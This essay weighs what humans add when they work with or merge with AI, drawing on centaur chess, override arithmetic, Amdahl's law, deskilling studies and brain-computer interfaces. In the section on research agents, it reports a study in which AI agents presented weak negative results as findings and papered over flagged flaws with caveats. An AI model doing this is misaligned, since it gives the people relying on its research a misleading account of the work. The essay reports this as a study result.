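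The next final supported his view. It ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins, and ten people shared the title. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2025) explains that all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player. In the following final, players had finished 54 per cent of the games by Tani's 2026 report, all of them draws.

These finals had no engine playing alone for comparison, so the draws don't prove that people add nothing. Chess may be a draw when both sides play well enough. If so, a strong engine makes no mistakes for its opponent to exploit, and even an excellent human idea wouldn't change the result. Either way, a human contribution that could decide a tournament in 2005 had become undetectable twenty years later. It seems to have faded over several years.

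Programs have also taken over the management skill that Kasparov admired. People in freestyle teams mostly decided which program to trust when two disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). The post describes a system that combined up to ten chess programs, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero, and switched to another when one got stuck. It played better than AlphaZero alone. Kasparov later described a few years of struggle for supremacy followed by "game over", with machines better at chess for the rest of human history, in a passage from his book *Deep Thinking* that Collins quotes in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*.

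This will probably happen more slowly in other fields than in chess, because a chess program can play millions of practice games against itself and learn each result at once. A doctor or a judge may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and so may the AI that advised them. But Edwards's bishop move shows that a human partner in any field has to recognise when the machine is wrong.

### When a pair can beat its better member

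Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a person checks every answer and can overrule it. If she corrects 30 of its 100 errors but also overturns 40 right answers, together they get 890 right, 10 fewer than the AI would have alone.

A person helps only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn by mistake. The table shows the results for the same person working with three different AIs. As in the example, she corrects 30 per cent of each AI's errors and overturns about 4.4 per cent of its right answers.

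| AI alone, out of 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Right answers she overturns | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 60 | 36 | 824 |
| 900 | 30 | 40 | 890 |
| 990 | 3 | 44 | 949 |

She helps the weakest AI, but with the strongest the pair gets 41 fewer answers right because of her, although her own ability hasn't changed. If *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *w* the share of its right answers that she overturns, the pair is right in *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw* of the cases. This is higher than *a* only when *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 9 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one, and if it is right 99 per cent of the time, more than 99 times as likely. She is 6.75 times as likely, so she stops helping once the AI is right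 in about 87 per cent of cases.

She could add something without being better than the AI overall. She might get only 700 cases right by herself and still help if those include many that the AI gets wrong. If she could solve 60 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong, the pair could score at most 960. To reach that score, she would have to overrule the AI in exactly those 60 cases without being told which they are. If she could solve none of the 100, even perfect judgement about when to overrule the AI wouldn't raise the score.

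A better process can make up for some of this, as it did in the freestyle tournament. Suppose the AI picks out the 100 cases it is least sure of, and 60 of its 100 errors are among them. The person decides only these cases and gets 65 right, where the AI would have got 40. This raises the score from 900 to 925. The method depends on an AI that can tell when it is unsure, and on cases that are hard for the AI but easier for the person, which may become rarer as the AI gets stronger.

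The same reasoning would apply inside a merged mind. If the human part could overrule the machine part without knowing when the machine was wrong, the merged mind would think less well than the machine alone, and if it never overruled the machine, the merged mind would think exactly as well as the machine. To raise the intelligence of the whole, the human part would need knowledge or ways of thinking that the machine lacked, and some way to recognise when to use them.

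### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested the idea of complementary strengths by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis that suited the results. For each experiment, they compared the combination with either the people or the AI, whichever did better alone.

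On average, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread around their average). Combinations did usually beat people working alone, so an experiment that never tested the AI by itself would have made the partnership look like a success. A hospital could easily make this mistake by comparing only doctors who use an AI with doctors who don't.

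The averages hid a difference between kinds of task. Combinations tended to lose at making decisions and showed more promise at creating things, such as text. One likely reason is that a writer can keep an AI's good paragraphs and discard the bad ones, while someone deciding a case has to accept or reject the whole answer. According to MIT Sloan's account of the paper, combinations also worked better when people alone outperformed the AI. This fits the table, in which the person helped only the weakest AI.

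These results are dated, because the search for studies ended about seven months after ChatGPT came out and most of the AI systems tested were far weaker than those of 2026. Stronger AI could make the problem worse, because people now have fewer errors to catch. It could also help, because a modern system can explain its answer, and a good explanation may make its mistakes easier to see.

Some newer evidence comes from peer review, in which scientists check one another's papers before publication. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They considered 81.8 per cent of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers had made to be correct. A panel of three AI reviewers criticised most of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only about half of the human panel's specific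 criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point in 20.9 per cent of comparisons, against 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers.

So a second AI reviewer adds less that is new than a second human does, even when each AI review is good. This kind of difference makes it worthwhile to combine human and AI reviews. The combination is also easier to benefit from, because reviewers add criticisms to a list without overruling anyone. A mistaken criticism wastes an editor's time but leaves the good ones in place, whereas the person in the earlier example lost a right answer each time she wrongly intervened. For work that people can divide this way, the experiment is more encouraging than the gloomy picture of 2024. But it measured the quality of the criticisms, not whether editors who had both kinds of review accepted better papers.

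A trial at the AI conference AAAI-26 gives some reason to doubt this. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9 per cent of the people surveyed found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8 per cent said one had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. About half thought the AI had missed points that a human would probably have caught. These are opinions, and people may overrate what humans notice.

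Human review is an unreliable standard. In 2014 and 2021 the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe these trials in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and add that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. An AI doesn't need to be very good to match a single reviewer on a test like that. What a person adds is harder to determine when two experts can't agree on the right answer.

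Expertise still matters a great deal in checking work that looks finished. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers asked an AI to choose the most relevant papers on a question and write a review of them. The review seemed competent, but only someone who knew the field could see its faults, and fixing them meant reading the papers, so the person best able to improve the review was someone who could have written it without the AI.

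### How much faster work can go with a person in it

A person can improve a result and still slow the work down. Suppose a task takes 10 hours, and 2 of them need a person's judgement. An AI does the other 8 hours of work 100 times faster, in just under 5 minutes. The whole task then takes 2.08 hours, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if the AI's share took no time, the task would still take 2 hours, so the most it could speed up is 5 times.

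This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers that split a job among many processors. If *p* is the share of the original time that can be sped up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, the whole task runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. In the example, *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 100. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* approaches zero and the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which is 5 here.

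The law explains why employers may want to take people out of the process even when they do their part well. Replacing an AI that is 100 times faster than a person with one that is a million times faster would raise the total gain only from 4.8 to 5. Cutting the human part from 2 hours to 30 minutes, and giving the other 90 minutes of work to the original AI, would raise it to almost 17. If checking the AI's output instead added an hour to the original 2, the gain would fall to about 3.2. A faster link between brain and machine might shorten the time a person spends reading and replying, but it would help less with the time spent thinking.

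*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mid-sized software firm ran into this limit. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year. The firm counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before they go in. The study followed 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, each active developer was producing about twice as many pull requests as before the goal was announced. Because other things were changing at the firm too, the researchers cautiously estimate that using AI raised an individual's output by about half.

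The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times what it had been, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers took on more of the work, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

These figures allow a rough test of Amdahl's law. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the firm was producing about 310 by April 2026. People had written comments on about 39 of the original 100, and they wrote comments on about 65 of the 310. That is about 1.7 times as many, close to the growth in the number of reviewers, so AI had done little to increase how much careful checking each reviewer did. The number that no person looked at rose from 11 to about 99. If the firm had required written comments on the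 same share as before, its reviewers could have covered only about 167 pull requests. It exceeded that limit by having people check a smaller share of the work.

It is uncertain how much harm this did. Developers were no more likely than before to undo a change after it had gone in, which suggests that some of the lost human checking had added little. But this is a crude measure, because it misses unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. Fewer people at the firm now know what the code does, too. He and colleagues say they found no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out slower damage. They also regard the gains as an upper bound, because the company was keen on AI and put no limit on spending for it.

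Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). One explanation is Amdahl's law, under which the steps that don't get faster limit the overall gain. If coding made up a little over a third of the work and became 2.8 times faster while everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by 30 per cent. Even instant coding would raise them by less than 60 per cent. This is only an illustration, since 180 per cent is the top of the range and some of the extra code may have had little value. Some of the slow steps also don't depend on a person's work at the company, which may have to wait for tests to run or for customers to reply.

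Science may be heading the same way as the software firm. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers used to take a long, polished paper as a sign of months of effort, but that AI can now produce one with little effort. Since AI can write papers faster than people can read them, Kostakos expects that it will eventually both write and review them. That may not happen, since journals could limit submissions instead. But they face the same choice as the software firm, because an organisation whose people can't keep up with the checking has to accept less work or let more of it through without them.

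### Where AI agents still need people

Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that AI agents do better on open-ended work when people are involved than when left alone. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two AI research papers that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the AI model, and further computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

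The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the human researchers', but tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within about ten hours and presented weak negative results as findings. Both stopped after spending less than half their credit.

The agents could often find out what was wrong. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents needed to redesign the experiments or start again, but they added caveats instead. A good human supervisor might have added a lot by telling them to abandon the approach, without doing any of the engineering.

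This evidence is limited to two papers, and the judges knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed similar faults when checked on one paper, but stronger models have come out since. In freestyle chess, engines playing alone went from losing before the quarter-finals to winning a qualifying stage within two years, so a weakness in research judgement in mid-2026 may not last.

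OpenAI's own experience also suggests that people are still useful. In September 2026, over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed someone to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A large minority needed no help. An agent's success rate can therefore include a good deal of human help, but the figure doesn't show how much skill that help took. A person might have improved the agent's thinking by spotting a false assumption, or only removed an obstacle by approving a purchase or supplying a missing file.

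Chess and research therefore give different answers for now. A person's ideas no longer measurably affect the results in chess, while research agents can do most of the labour but still need someone to tell them when the work isn't good enough. This may be partly because success is easier to measure in chess. Few papers can be scored as reliably as a chess game, and even expert committees disagree about them. If so, people will keep adding skill longest in fields where good work is hardest to define, though their contribution will also be hardest to prove there.

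### Skill, goals and responsibility

A person who can't improve an AI's answers may still have a reason to be involved, such as setting the goal or answering for what happens. Setting the goal means choosing the standard by which results are judged, while contributing skill means improving the results by that standard. The example of the 1,000 cases took a standard for granted, because it assumed that each case had a right answer. Even if an AI got all 1,000 right, that wouldn't settle whether anyone should have asked those questions.

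A person can therefore be less skilled than an AI and still keep the other two roles. A patient who knows no medicine can decide that she would prefer two good years at home to four in and out of hospital. Her doctor, or an AI, can tell her what each treatment is likely to do, and may know better than she does how patients feel about it afterwards. But she is choosing what the treatment is for, not forecasting its results, and she would have a claim to make that choice even if an AI could predict perfectly what she would choose.

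The boundary between goals and skill isn't always this clear. In the research experiment, deciding whether a result was worth publishing partly meant choosing a standard and partly required expert judgement, which the agents got wrong. A company director may say that she sets the goals while relying on an AI to tell her which goals are realistic. The more she relies on that advice, the less choosing the goals herself protects her from the AI's mistakes.

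It is easier to make a person responsible for an AI's decisions than to ensure that they judge those decisions well. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to sign every AI diagnosis. If she overrules the AI as often as the person in the example did, the rule makes patients' diagnoses worse. If she signs everything, the diagnoses are as good as the AI's, and there is still someone to investigate or sue when one is wrong. This accountability can be useful because it gives her and the hospital a reason to choose the AI carefully and to stop using it if it fails. But patients may think the signature means a doctor has checked the diagnosis. At the software firm, about half of all pull requests got human approval without any written comment, and nobody can tell from the record which ones the reviewer had understood.

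The case for merging depends mainly on whether the person's skill improves the combined system's thinking. If the machine part thought just as well without her, she could still set its goals and a court could still hold her responsible for what it did, but neither requires a brain implant.

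## Do people lose the abilities they hand over to AI?

A person who checks an AI's work can improve it only if she stays good at the work herself. People who drive everywhere walk less, and some become less fit. If AI has the same effect on thinking, a person could become less able to improve its work the longer she uses it.

People who hand tasks to AI could end up doing worse without it in three ways. A skill they already have may fade because they no longer practise it. They may never learn a skill because the AI has always done the task for them. Or they may still have the skill but not bother to use it. Practice can bring back a faded skill, but someone who never had it has to start from the beginning, and someone who has it but doesn't use it may only need a reason to. Most studies test people without the AI and find them doing worse, which any of the three could explain.

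### Skills that people already have

The main evidence that AI can weaken an experienced professional's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before and after it was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

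A fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but the software may not have caused it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that this extra workload might explain the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect how many adenomas they find.

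The study's other figures are another reason for caution. With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was no better than their rate before the software was introduced. Either the software did not make up for the skill the doctors had lost, or some other change had affected every examination. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

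Even if the software was responsible, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to forget what a growth looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the software. If so, the doctors still had the skill but had stopped using it fully, although the paper's title calls this deskilling. A longer study at a single centre, which had detection software in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, found no evidence of deskilling.

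Marcin Romańczyk, one of the Polish researchers, told MedPage Today (2025) that his team calls the decline "the Google Maps effect", after drivers who can no longer find their way with an ordinary map. Satellite navigation is a closer parallel to AI than the car is, because it takes over the mental work of finding a route, which the car had left to the driver. Someone who follows spoken directions can reach the same address many times without learning how the streets connect.

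Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers for a study published in 2020. Those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used navigation more in the meantime. Thirteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, and drivers whose memory was already getting worse may have started relying on the device more.

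### Skills that people never learn

Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence that people fail to learn what an AI does for them. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. Teachers reviewed a mathematics topic, then the pupils practised on problems and took a closed-book exam with very similar ones. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and others had a tutor that used the same AI model but gave hints and withheld the answers.

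In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils without AI averaged about 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 in the exam. Pupils with the chatbot scored about 14 points higher in practice but 5 points (17 per cent) lower in the exam. They didn't think they had learned any less. The chatbot gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain the lower exam scores. The researchers think pupils used it as a crutch, and the message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" The exam came straight after the practice, so it measured what pupils learned from one lesson, not whether they were worse at mathematics a year later.

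Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a library (a ready-made collection of code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the group that had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. That group hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The gap in scores was widest for debugging, which means finding and fixing errors. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

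How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Four programmers who left all the coding to it averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 per cent, and took less than three minutes longer to finish the tasks. These groups are tiny, and the people who asked about concepts may already have been more eager to learn.

Longer studies cover many more people but can't control who uses AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs that AI was replacing their practice improved more slowly. This link didn't appear among users who had reached two elite competitions, perhaps because they used AI to add to their practice. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with tutoring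 software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

These findings don't show how widespread the damage is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people, it says, but capture the work they did and not what they learned. The paper doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

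### Abilities that people stop using

Some of what looks like lost ability may be reduced effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems and let a randomly chosen group use an AI that already had the solutions. They then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. In the first experiment, the AI group got 57 per cent of these right and the others 74 per cent, but the way the researchers excluded weaker participants may have exaggerated the gap. They corrected this in a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, where the AI group got 71 per cent right and the others 77 per cent.

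A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions, but the AI group had missed some practice, and some of them may also have become less willing to try. In the first experiment they skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, against 11 per cent for the others, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer. In the second they skipped 10 per cent against 7, a difference that could be due to chance. Results in the second experiment varied with how people had used the AI.

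| Use of the AI | People | Final problems right | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

All four groups had scored about the same on a test beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, so the table can't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

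*PAUSE* describes a 2025 MIT Media Lab study that recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people while they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity in brain networks for memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. Some of these effects persisted when they later wrote without help, which the researchers called "cognitive debt".

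In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. Even if the recordings were sound, they would prove little about lasting harm. A person in a lift uses her leg muscles less than a person on the stairs, but this doesn't mean her legs have become weaker. The claim of a lingering effect depends on the later session, which only 18 of the 54 participants attended.

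*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) discusses a survey in which office workers and other professionals who often used AI also reported less mental effort and a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". This may be a sensible use of their time, but most of them presumably learned to judge the work by doing it, and their successors may not get that chance.

### Tools that leave some of the work to the user

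The harm depends a good deal on what the AI does for the user. In the Turkish experiment, pupils whose AI tutor gave hints scored 36 points higher in practice than those with only books, but almost the same in the exam. The hints prevented the loss but produced no measurable gain, although these pupils believed they had done better.

Other AI tutors have improved learning. Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested 274 people on mathematics problems. Those given help written by ChatGPT learned more than those given none, and about as much as those given help written by human tutors. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes a trial with fewer than 200 students, who learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class. Harvard students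 may be unusually good at teaching themselves, so the tutor might not work as well elsewhere.

The best of these tools make learners do some of the thinking, which suits schools because their purpose is to help students learn. An employer who needs a report by noon has little reason to buy an AI that gives hints instead of writing the report.

### Does it matter if the AI is always there?

A defender of AI can reply that lost skills matter little when the tool is always available. Most adults use a calculator for long multiplication, and few regret being slow to do it in their heads. Keeping up a skill also takes time that people could spend on something else.

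This is a good reply for arithmetic, because calculators almost never make mistakes and are easy to replace. It is weaker when people need the skill to check the tool. In the example of the 1,000 cases, the person corrected 60 of the weakest AI's errors and overturned 36 of its right answers, which raised the score from 800 to 824. Suppose years of relying on the AI halve her ability to spot its errors. She would then correct only 30 errors and still overturn 36 right answers, so the pair would score 794, which is worse than the AI alone.

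The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill they would need to check an AI's code. A future AI might make so few mistakes that nobody needs to check its code. A programmer's lost skill would then not harm the results, but she would have no skill left to contribute.

The reply also fails if the tool can break down or someone can take it away. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to minimise their use of autopilot so they could still fly safely when it failed. Better autopilots make it harder to keep this skill, because a pilot who takes over only once in a thousand flights gets no practice on the others.

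A user couldn't leave a permanent brain implant at home, so she would have to think without it only if it failed or its maker stopped supporting it. But she would probably rely on it more than on a separate device. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. An implant that answered as soon as she wondered about something would make getting help almost effortless. Shen and Tamkin suspect that composing a question helps people learn, and they expect people to learn less with tools that don't require one.

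She would also find it harder to notice what she had lost. The Turkish pupils didn't realise they had learned less, and the researchers found out only by taking the chatbot away. Doctors might have to switch off an implant to run the same test. An adult who merged with an AI would at least start with the skills she had learned, but someone who had the implant from childhood might never develop the judgement to question it.

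An implant might be a better tutor than any chatbot if it could detect when its user was close to solving a problem and hold back the answer. Nobody has built one that does this. Users would also have to keep choosing to work problems out more slowly while colleagues with the same implant got the answers immediately.

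## How much information can pass between a brain and a computer?

An implant that answered its user as soon as she wondered about something would need a fast connection to her brain in both directions. Musk has described speed as the purpose of Neuralink. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. "It's just too slow" (quoted in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister, 2024). In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain interfaces, Pugnet (2026) calls this "the bandwidth problem" and argues that AI keeps getting more capable while people still try to steer it with keyboards, screens and clicks. Both arguments assume that people have much more to communicate than their hands and voices allow.

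### From a neuron to a cursor

A neuron sends a message by firing an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. A nearby electrode picks up the pulse as a small change in voltage. When a paralysed woman tries to move her hand, her motor cortex still becomes active, although the signals no longer reach her muscles. An implant in her motor cortex amplifies the voltages, filters out noise and sends a running record of the pulses to a computer.

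The computer needs a decoder, a program that turns patterns of activity into commands. To train it, engineers ask the woman to imagine following a moving dot with her hand, and the decoder learns which patterns go with which directions. One electrode might register 40 pulses a second when she tries to move right and 10 when she tries to move left, so a reading of 35 suggests right. The decoder combines many such weak clues to move the cursor. She sees where it goes and corrects it, as she would with a mouse. Neuralink's participants start by trying to move a hand but stop thinking about the hand within minutes, according to the company's account in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*.

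A decoder can't find information that the signal doesn't contain. *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* (2026) states as a theorem that if the signal has no statistical connection with what the user intends, no decoder can do better than guessing. More electrodes usually help because they supply more information about the user's intention, but the amount of data recorded can far exceed the amount of information conveyed. A thousand electrodes, each measured 20,000 times a second with 10 bits of precision, produce 200 million bits a second. The decoder may reduce these to a cursor movement that conveys fewer than ten bits a second.

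*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes between the capacity of the device, the brain states that a decoder can tell apart, and what a person can choose, confirm and express. Companies often advertise the number of electrodes, which is a measure of capacity, but Musk's argument is about what a person can express.

### Ways to reach the brain

The choice of sensor involves a compromise between a clear signal, wide coverage and safety.

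| Method | What it detects | Coverage | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in brain tissue | The firing of single neurons and small groups | Small patches around the electrodes | Brain surgery, infection, electrodes that move |
| Electrodes in a blood vessel | The combined activity of many neurons near the vessel | Areas beside a vein wide enough for the device | Blood clots, damage to the vessel |
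| Ultrasound | Changes in blood flow that follow neural activity | Large areas, including deep ones | Few if it works through the intact skull |
| Molecules or nanoparticles | Depends on the design | In principle, most of the brain | Largely unknown, including how to remove them |

Only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted BCI in clinical trials, according to Infobae's report on the start-up Bridge Neurotech. They include at least 21 volunteers with Neuralink's device, by the company's own count in January 2026. Neuralink's trials in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Britain include work on computer control, robotic arms and speech. In July 2026 the company released a video of a participant driving an electric wheelchair by thought. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *420亿估值背后* (2026), says this demonstrates feasibility but that Neuralink still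 has to provide fuller evidence of safety, stability and effectiveness.

Electrodes placed in brain tissue give the clearest signal, but they may not stay where the surgeon put them. Weeks after Arbaugh's operation in 2024, several electrode threads slipped out of his brain and he lost control of the cursor. Neuralink restored his control by changing the software that read the remaining signals. The company, which has a strong interest in reporting good results, says that later fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and that it has recorded no serious adverse events linked to the device.

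On 31 December 2025, Musk wrote that Neuralink would begin high-volume production in 2026 and move to almost entirely automated surgery, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. The threads would pass through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, so surgeons would no longer have to remove part of that membrane. Quicker surgery would help the company treat more people if regulators approve the implant. Paradromics, a rival in Texas, also puts electrodes into the cortex. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it permission for a small trial of an implant to restore speech.

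Synchron's implant, the Stentrode, can be placed without opening the skull. It is a mesh tube like the stents that hold arteries open. A doctor inserts it through the jugular vein and uses a catheter to guide it to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. In a study of six people, placing the device took a median of 20 minutes, and over a year nobody had a serious adverse event in the brain or blood vessels that was linked to it, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*. This route is safer but gives a less detailed signal, because the vessel wall separates the electrodes from the neurons. Users of the first version could still send messages, shop online and control an iPad.

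Synchron began testing the second version at several American centres in spring 2026, then stopped the trial because the device didn't perform as expected in the first volunteers. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) describes the findings of *WIRED*, which broke the story in November. Synchron says the fault lies in the lead, the cable that carries signals from the implant to its electronics, and that it had found no safety problem when it chose to pause the trial. If so, the fault counts against this version's engineering more than against the blood-vessel route. But Synchron is also developing a separate device that will go "beyond the blood vessels", and its chief executive has spoken of reaching several brain regions at once, which is hard to do from a vein.

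Devices worn outside the head carry less risk, but bone and skin weaken the brain's electrical signals. Ultrasound avoids this problem by measuring blood flow instead. High-frequency sound bounces off moving red blood cells, and the echoes show how fast the blood is flowing and in which direction. Active neurons need more blood, so changes in flow indicate which areas are working. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond, while neurons fire in thousandths of a second. Ultrasound technology might therefore be able to detect that someone is listening or planning a movement long before it advances enough to follow her speech word by word.

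Two companies are trying to use ultrasound to connect brains and computers. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in its first round from investors including OpenAI. Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million and wants to make a wearable device. Its founder, Will Biederman, developed the chip in Neuralink's first implants. He and two of Merge's founders had earlier set up a non-profit laboratory to explore ultrasound, which detected brain signals linked to hearing in patients with brain injuries. *‘The pieces are finally in place’: Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge's first human study is enrolling healthy adults and people who have had part of the skull replaced with certain artificial materials. Neither company has shown that a signal from outside the skull is good enough to turn thoughts into precise commands.

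Merge also hopes to use biology. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes a plan to combine "biology, devices, and AI" to connect with the brain "at much higher bandwidth". OpenAI is an investor, and the plan is still an aim rather than a result. One of Merge's founders, the Caltech scientist Mikhail Shapiro, is known for work on tiny gas-filled protein shells that show up in ultrasound. If neurons carried molecules like these, ultrasound might detect the activity of the cells as well as the blood around them. But the molecules would first have to get into the neurons, probably through gene therapy, and would be hard to remove if a patient changed her mind.

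Subsense, which Kurzweil advises, faces a similar problem with the nanoparticles its users would inhale. The company would have to show that enough particles reach the right neurons, that a cap can read their signals, and that the particles leave the body or remain there safely. Nobody yet knows how much information the method would carry.

### How to measure the connection

Engineers compare interfaces by their information transfer rate, the number of bits a second that a person can reliably convey. As in Ashby's example of the plumbers, a choice among *N* equally likely options conveys log₂ *N* bits if nothing goes wrong. A formula that the neuroscientist Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues made standard allows for mistakes:

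*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1))

Here *B* is the number of bits per selection, and *P* is the probability that the interface selects what the user meant. Suppose a woman spells by choosing among 32 symbols and the interface gets 95 per cent of them right. With no mistakes, each selection would convey 5 bits. The mistakes reduce this by about 0.53 bits, to 4.47. A little over half of the loss comes from not knowing whether a particular symbol is wrong, and the rest comes from not knowing which of the other 31 she meant if it is. At one selection a second, she conveys 4.47 bits a second.

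The formula assumes that she wants each symbol equally often and that mistakes are spread evenly over the other symbols. It can also make a bad interface look better than it is. If she doubles her pace and her accuracy falls to 60 per cent, the formula gives about 4.1 bits a second, only slightly less than before. But if she has to delete every mistake, each wrong selection cancels a right one, and her progress falls from 0.9 symbols a second to 0.4.

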